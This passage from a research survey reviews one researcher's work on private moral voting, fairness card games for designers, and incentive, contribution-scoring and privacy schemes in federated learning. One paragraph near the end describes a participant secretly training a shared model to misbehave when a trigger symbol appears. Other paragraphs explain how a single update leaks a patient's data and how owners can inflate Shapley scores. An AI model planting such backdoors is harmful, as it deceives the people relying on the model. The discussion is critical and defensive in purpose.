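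With 200 voters, B at 2 and ε at 1, the collector's noise has a scale of 0.02. Each voter's own noise has a scale of 4. Much of it cancels out in the average, but what remains has a standard deviation of 0.4, about 14 times the collector's 0.028. The Moral Machine data have 23 features, so with a cap of 2 the average size of a weight is at most 0.087. The voters' noise would therefore be much larger than the typical weight, while the collector's would be small enough to leave the weights usable.

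Wang and colleagues also tried adding noise to the formula that each voter's computer uses to find the weights. This was much more accurate than adding it to the finished weights, and voters still didn't have to trust the collector. However, the guarantee is weaker because it covers any single answer but not a voter's answers as a whole.

They tested these methods on artificial voters and on 200 people from the Moral Machine, who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They measured accuracy as the share of test cases in which the noisy weights gave the same decision as the true ones. Without privacy protection, the original method scored 98.2% on the Moral Machine data. When noise was added by the collector or to the formula, accuracy stayed above 80% for ε over 0.3 and above 90% for ε over 1. Adding noise to each voter's finished weights gave the lowest accuracy throughout. Accuracy rose with the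 number of voters and fell with the number of features. The paper puts the limit in Google's Chrome browser at 9 per user, so these values of ε are not unusually lax.

### Whether an average can be ethical

High accuracy in these tests means that protecting privacy does little harm to performance. It does not show that the decisions are right. There is a decent case for voting, because somebody has to settle in advance what the car will do, and a vote gives the public a say in something that manufacturers would otherwise decide alone. Privacy may also encourage people to answer honestly.

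But averaging weights is different from majority rule. If three voters give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.7, the average is −0.1, and the car goes against two of them. Strong preferences should arguably count for more, but the weights come from how consistently people choose. Up to the cap, a voter who never hesitates has more influence than one who finds the dilemma hard, even though the second may have thought about it more carefully. The estimates are also rough, because 13 answers are too few to determine 23 weights.

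Like ethics shaping, averaging preserves any prejudice that most people share. If most voters would rather save an executive than a homeless person, a car that follows the average will do the same, and differential privacy will protect the voters but not the homeless person. Designers could leave social value out of the model, which would be hard to object to, but that is an ethical decision they have to make themselves before anyone votes.

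### Card games for designers

Yu's students Ying Shu and Jiehuang Zhang worked on an earlier stage of development, when a team is still deciding what to build. Their card game, Fairness in Design, is for engineers who know little about fairness and is also available online. Shu presented it in a master's thesis, *Fairness in design* (2021), and Zhang, Shu and Yu presented it in a journal article, *Fairness in Design* (2023). Yu provided the initial direction and edited the drafts, according to Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Methodology and Tools For Designing Ethical Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), which Yu supervised.

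In the game described on the project's website, *fairness in design*, a team chooses a product, real or fictional, and a card for its type of application, such as a life-critical system or home entertainment. Each player takes the role of someone who uses the product or is affected by it, and draws one of ten fairness cards. The card gives a definition of fairness from machine-learning research, its formula, and an example of a bank using a predictive model to decide on loans. Players then write down what could go right and wrong for the person they represent if the product followed that definition. The team shuffles the answers and reads them out anonymously so that people can be frank, then rates how important each definition is for the product.

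The definitions can conflict, which is a good reason to discuss them early. Suppose 80 out of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, and 40 out of 100 from another. A bank that knew who would repay, and lent only to them, would satisfy "equal opportunity", which requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay. It would violate "demographic parity", which requires equal approval rates for the groups as a whole. A player in the role of a rejected applicant may see this very differently from one playing the bank's manager. The game reveals this disagreement but has no rule for resolving it.

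Shu and Zhang tried the game with 24 researchers and engineers who had worked on AI systems, split into ten teams. The participants rated their own abilities before and after playing. Afterwards, 14 felt able to make decisions about fairness, up from 6. Their ratings for spotting fairness problems rose significantly at the usual 95% level. Their ratings for choosing a suitable definition and for seeing other people's perspectives also improved, but these gains were significant only at the 90% level. Shu reports that 67% would recommend the game and 79% were interested in using it in future projects.

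A companion game, Explainability in Design, deals with how well people can understand an AI system. In *EID*, Zhang and Yu reduced the subject to six principles. Players pick the ones that matter most for their product and consider practical questions, such as when a user needs an explanation and how detailed it should be. After playing, 19 of 35 participants felt confident about making complex decisions on explainability, compared with 7 before. Ratings for choosing criteria and spotting problems rose significantly, but ratings for seeing other people's perspectives did not, even though role-playing is central to the game.

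These results show that people felt more capable after a session meant to build their capability. Nobody checked whether their products became fairer or easier to understand. Zhang acknowledged that people's reports about themselves often differ from what they do, and hoped to run studies with hundreds of participants. Another weakness is that engineers played all the roles. An actual rejected borrower might raise something that engineers imagining the part had not thought of.

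An experiment by other researchers suggests a better way to test such tools. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, put short ethical prompts into a simplified tool for building machine-learning models. Their study had only 34 participants, but they compared separate groups and evaluated the fairness of the outcomes as well as the users' experience.

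The journal article on Explainability in Design had eight citations in the Crossref database, which is weak evidence of whether companies play the game. They might not, because Zhang found that most AI developers saw fairness and explainability as an unnecessary sacrifice of performance and were unwilling to make it unless a project specifically required it. The card game can help a team that has been told to build a fair system, but it gives other teams little reason to play it.

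## Fairness, payment and privacy in federated learning, 2019–2026

Federated learning relies on data owners, the people or organizations that join the training with their own data. Participation is voluntary, and owners who feel cheated can leave with their data, so developers have a practical reason to care about fairness. Since 2019 Yu has worked mainly on how to measure and reward owners' contributions while keeping their data private.

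### How federated learning works

*Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (Shi, Yu and Leung, 2021) describes a typical round of training. A server chooses some data owners and sends them the current model. Each owner trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the process repeats until the model is accurate enough.

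The server usually averages the updates, weighting each by the amount of data used to produce it. Suppose one hospital has 300 records and another has 100, and training raises one of the model's parameters by 0.4 at the first and lowers it by 0.2 at the second. The server then raises that parameter by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

Yu, Qiang Yang and others wrote the 2019 book *Federated Learning*, which Yu calls the first monograph on the subject. It distinguishes three settings. In horizontal federated learning, data owners hold the same kind of information about different people, as two hospitals might. In vertical federated learning, they hold different information about the same people. Yu's slides *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, from about 2022, give the example of a bank, a retailer and a ride-sharing company that want to find creditworthy customers. The bank knows how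 people use its services, the retailer knows what they buy, and the ride-sharing company knows how they travel. Federated transfer learning is for cases where the companies have too few customers in common for vertical federated learning to work.

### What an update reveals

Yu's own surveys of attacks show that moving training to where the data are does not always preserve privacy, contrary to the flat claim on one of those slides. In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) divide the main attacks into poisoning, which corrupts the training, and inference, which extracts private information from it.

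An owner's update can reveal its data because the owner computes the update from that data. For example, a simple model might multiply a patient's age and blood pressure by two weights and add a constant. Suppose a clinic trains it for one step on a single patient, aged 70 with a blood pressure of 150, and the prediction is off by 0.2. With the usual squared-error method, the weights change in proportion to 0.2 × 70 = 14 and 0.2 × 150 = 30, and the constant changes in proportion to 0.2. Anyone who sees the update can divide each weight's change by the constant's change to recover the patient's age and blood pressure.

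Training on many patients at once blends their records, which makes this much harder, but attackers have other methods. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe one in which an adversary joins as an ordinary participant and uses a generative model to learn about the other participants' data.

Owners can add noise to their updates, as in the private voting method, or encrypt them. Noise reduces accuracy. Encryption can stop the server from reading an update, but it also makes it harder for the server to tell whether someone has poisoned it. Recruiting widely makes both privacy attacks and poisoning more likely. In the abstract of his 2023 talk *Contribution and Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, Yu acknowledged that a federation has to keep attracting good data owners, and that its openness also lets in people who want to exploit others' private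 information.

### Paying owners who have to wait

Data owners who join federated learning have to supply computing power and risk a leak, and they may be helping a competitor, yet much research assumes that they accept every invitation to take part. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, imagine several banks that want to build a credit model for small businesses. A large bank with good data may hold back, since smaller banks could use the shared model to take some of its market.

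Payment could make up for this, but a new federation may have little money because its model earns nothing until it is trained and brought to market. Yu and seven co-authors addressed this delay in *A Fairness-aware Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning* (2020) and its journal version, *A Sustainable Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning*. In each round, their scheme divides the available budget and carries forward what the federation still owes.

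The scheme reuses the queue method from Yu's crowdsourcing research, with unpaid costs in place of unfinished tasks. Each owner has a "regret" queue, Y, which grows by the owner's costs and shrinks by the payments received. A second queue, Q, tracks waiting. It grows by a set amount, λ, in every round in which the owner still has unpaid costs, and also shrinks with each payment. The scheme weighs payments to high contributors against the expected growth of both queues, an objective that Tu and colleagues call "value-minus regret drift". Maximizing it gives each owner a weight of

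u = ½ × (ωq + Y + c + Q + λ)

where q is the owner's contribution in the round, c is the cost of making it, and ω sets how much contributions matter. The scheme then splits the round's budget in proportion to these weights.

Suppose ω is 1, and A and B both contribute 10 at a cost of 4. The federation owes A nothing. B has 8 in unpaid costs, a waiting queue of 4 and a λ of 4. A's weight is 7 and B's is 15, so from a budget of 11, A gets 3.5 and B gets 7.5. A gets less than half as much as B for the same work because B has been waiting to be paid.

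The scheme counts three things as unfair: paying owners without regard to contribution, letting some owners build up much more regret or wait much longer than others, and letting regret and waiting fluctuate from round to round, so that owners cannot tell what to expect. In the group's experiments, the scheme attracted more high-quality data owners than five other ways of sharing payments.

An obvious weakness is that an owner with worthless data and costs of 10 would get a weight of at least 5, not far behind A's. Each extra dollar of claimed cost raises that weight at once, and any part that stays unpaid raises it again later. This would matter less if the server could check the claims, but the scheme relies on owners to report the quantity and quality of their own data.

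*A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2020) adapts a type of auction to try to make reporting costs truthfully the best strategy for data owners. In the simplest case, two owners with equally good data report costs of 4 and 6, and the server chooses the cheaper one but pays 6. That owner would gain nothing by claiming 5 instead of 4, and would lose the sale by claiming 7. Shi and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee truthful reports in practice. Ng, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a game with Yu to study how people behave under such schemes, described in *A Multi-player Game for Studying Federated Learning Incentive Schemes*.

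### Measuring what each owner adds

Instead of relying on owners' reports, a server can measure how much each owner's data improves the model. The standard tool is the Shapley value, a participant's average added value over all the orders in which the participants could join. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% with no owners' data, 60% with owner A's, 70% with owner B's and 80% with both. A adds 10 points whether A joins first or second, and B adds 20 either way. Their Shapley values are therefore 10 and 20 points, which add up to the full 30-point gain.

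The order usually does matter. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which owners A and B are each worth 50 alone and C only 10. A and B together are worth 60, either of them with C is worth 90, and all three are worth 100. The Shapley values are 35 for A, 35 for B and 30 for C. C does badly alone but supplies what the others lack, whereas A and B largely duplicate each other. A scheme that paid each owner for what they could achieve alone would badly undervalue C.

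For the exact calculation, the server would need a model trained from scratch for every possible group of owners. Each additional owner doubles the number of groups. Counting the empty group, two owners form four, ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million.

GTG-Shapley, which Yu helped develop, avoids the retraining. The server keeps each owner's update from every round. It estimates how the model would have performed with only owners A and C by adding their two updates, weighted by the size of their data, to the model from the start of the round and testing the result. The owners do no extra work. Testing took 98.5% of the computing time in an earlier method of this kind, so GTG-Shapley also skips tests that are unlikely to matter. It skips rounds that barely improve the model, and stops working through an order of owners once the remaining ones can add little. Because the owner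 who comes first tends to look most valuable, it rotates the owners through the first places.

Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley on images of handwritten digits divided among ten simulated owners. When every owner had the same amount and mix of data, it was 7.4 times as fast as the best competing method. They also tried datasets of different sizes, wrong labels, noisy images, and owners who each held mostly one or two digits. The estimates stayed within 0.01 of the true Shapley values in every setting except the last. GTG-Shapley was still the most accurate approximation there, but contribution scores matter most in that setting, because real companies and hospitals tend to have different kinds of data.

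### Problems with contribution scores

The shortcut changes what the scores measure. By the tenth round, the shared model already reflects nine rounds of B's updates, so a reconstructed "model without B" leaves out only B's latest update. *Ripple Shapley*, a paper by Zeng, Tian and colleagues from another group, criticizes existing Shapley methods for overlooking how influence spreads over time and for requiring so much computation. Ignoring rounds with little improvement also hurts owners who join late, since everyone scores zero in those rounds. The Shapley value is supposed to remove the advantage of coming first, but GTG-Shapley does so only within a round.

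Scores also depend on the test data. A hospital that treats a rare disease will seem to add nothing if the test set contains no patients with it. Owners can exploit the scoring by registering the same data twice. If two owners have identical data that add 10 points in total, each earns 5. If one of them registers twice, that owner holds two of three equal shares and earns 6.7, leaving the other with 3.3.

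There is also a conflict with privacy, because the server has to keep and recombine individual updates, which are what an attacker would want. In the healthcare system in Yu's slides, which uses GTG-Shapley, a hospital and a pharmaceutical company send encrypted updates and share the keys with each other. This helps stop the server from reading the updates, but does little against a participant who has a key and intercepts one.

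According to the slides, the healthcare system was in use and won an award for innovative applications of AI in 2022. A separate system at the Chinese company ENN Group trained a model with 29 million parameters to find faults in industrial equipment. Yu's team sent only the important blocks of the model, which cut the data transferred from 368 to 104 gigabytes and the retraining time from 52 to 14.5 hours. Sending that much data at the system's limit of 2 megabytes per second would take almost exactly those times, so the saving comes from communication. These are the team's own figures, and they don't measure whether data owners found their scores fair.

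Yu has also helped organize the field. Yang, Fan and Yu edited a 2020 volume on privacy and incentives. The slides also list a series of workshops and an IEEE standard for federated learning, P3652. Yu is vice chair of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society's standards committee.

### Better models instead of money

Collaborative fairness rewards better contributors with better models. It can be used where a federation has no money to distribute, or where data owners care more about their competitors than about payment. In *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019), which Yu co-wrote, owners assess each other's data without seeing the raw records. They earn points for what they share and spend them on other owners' updates, so each ends up with a different model.

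In a paper Yu did not co-write, Lyu and colleagues gave the job of assessing participants to the server. It tests each participant's update and turns the resulting accuracy into a reputation, using a formula that exaggerates differences. A participant with a 0.3 share of the total accuracy scores about four times as high for that round as one with a 0.1 share. Participants with higher reputations receive more of the combined updates. In the experiments with datasets of different sizes, the server expelled anyone whose reputation fell below a third of an equal share.

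They measured fairness by the correlation between the accuracy of participants' models when trained alone and the accuracy of their final models. Their method scored close to the maximum of 1 in some tests, and its best contributor got a model about as accurate as ordinary federated learning would provide. But the measure is poor, because participants who never collaborated would keep their own models and score a perfect 1. The fairness comparison with ordinary federated learning is also artificial. Ordinary federated learning gives everyone the same model, which makes the correlation undefined, so the researchers had to change the procedure to create small differences between the models.

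The main objection to collaborative fairness is that it can leave participants with little data worse off. Suppose a rural clinic's own model is 60% accurate, a city hospital's is 80%, and a model trained on both datasets would be 85%. Collaborative fairness might give the hospital the 85% model and the clinic one at 70%. If the server expelled the clinic for contributing too little, the clinic would be back near 60%. Its patients would get worse diagnoses because their clinic is small, even though giving it a copy of the better model would cost almost nothing.

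The best reply is that the hospital might otherwise refuse to join, and 70% is better than 60%. That argument works well for competing banks but much less well for public hospitals, which could agree to share. If money is available, paying the hospital is better for patients because the clinic can keep the best model.

### Fairness to owners and fairness to people

Shi and colleagues classify seven notions of fairness by whom they protect. The three in the 2020 payment scheme concern data owners' rewards. Two others, fair chances of selection and similar accuracy for every owner, also mainly serve the owners. Only the remaining two are designed to protect the people who eventually use the model. Group fairness reduces differences in how a model's decisions treat groups, and "good-intent" fairness improves results for whichever group the model serves worst.

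A federation can do well on one kind of fairness and badly on the other. Shi and colleagues describe an image-recognition model that may work much better for young people because it was trained on the phones of many young people and few older ones. Paying each phone's owner in exact proportion to their contribution would not help the older users. It could make things worse if the test images also came mostly from young people, because older people's data would then seem less valuable.

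Some methods try to protect the worst-served group by giving more weight to participants for whom the model makes larger errors, but a malicious participant can inflate its errors to skew the model in its favour. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), a survey from another group, also connects fairness with participants' unequal resources and balanced performance.

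A model can meet both kinds of fairness and still be unsafe. A participant could supply useful data while secretly training the model to misbehave when a particular symbol appears in an image. If the symbol never appears in the test set, the participant could earn a high contribution score, and the model could treat every group equally until somebody used the symbol.

### Competing for data owners, 2024–2026

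Yu's later research with Xiaoli Tang treats federated learning as a market in which data consumers pay data owners to help train their models. Their *Agent-oriented Joint Decision Support for Data Owners in Auction-based Federated Learning* (2024) helps an owner decide how many training tasks to accept, how many to delegate and what to charge. It closely resembles the 2016 scheme for crowd workers, which also used backlogs, reputations and trusted contacts, but the tasks are training jobs.

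Tang and Yu's *Reputation-aware Revenue Allocation for Auction-based Federated Learning* (AAAI 2025) is written from the point of view of the intermediary, a marketplace that competes with others for data owners and decides what share of its revenue to pay them. Owners rate a marketplace as satisfactory if it pays at least their past average, and the Beta Reputation System turns these ratings into a score that guides other owners.

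The marketplace also has a regret queue, which grows when it raises payments and still loses owners. In the 2020 scheme, regret measured what a federation owed its data owners. Here it measures what a marketplace has spent on them in vain. The rule for the next total payment is

payment = last payment + change in number of owners − ρ − regret

where ρ is the weight given to profit. Suppose a marketplace paid out 400 last time, its revenue is now 1,000, ρ is 0.1 and it has no regret. If it has gained 20 owners, it pays out 419.9, or 42% of revenue. If it has lost 20, it pays out 379.9, or 38%.

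The derivation treats the change in the number of owners as given, so it cannot account for the possibility that higher pay would attract more of them. The formula also adds a number of people to an amount of money, so its result depends on the currency.

The method nevertheless did well in simulation. When 600 owners were available for 2,000 tasks at a time, marketplaces using it earned 65% more revenue on average and attracted 151% more owners than those using the better of two alternatives. When owners were plentiful, the gains were 33% and 47%. But one alternative picked the owners' share at random, and the other always paid the lowest share allowed. Tang and Yu did not test a steady, generous share, which a sensible competitor would probably try first.

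In every test, the owners received at least 30% but less than half of the money, and the marketplaces kept the rest. Reputation scores, which averaged around 0.5 under the new method, do little to correct this because owners compare each payment only with what they earned before. If every marketplace paid badly for long enough, owners would come to rate bad pay as satisfactory.
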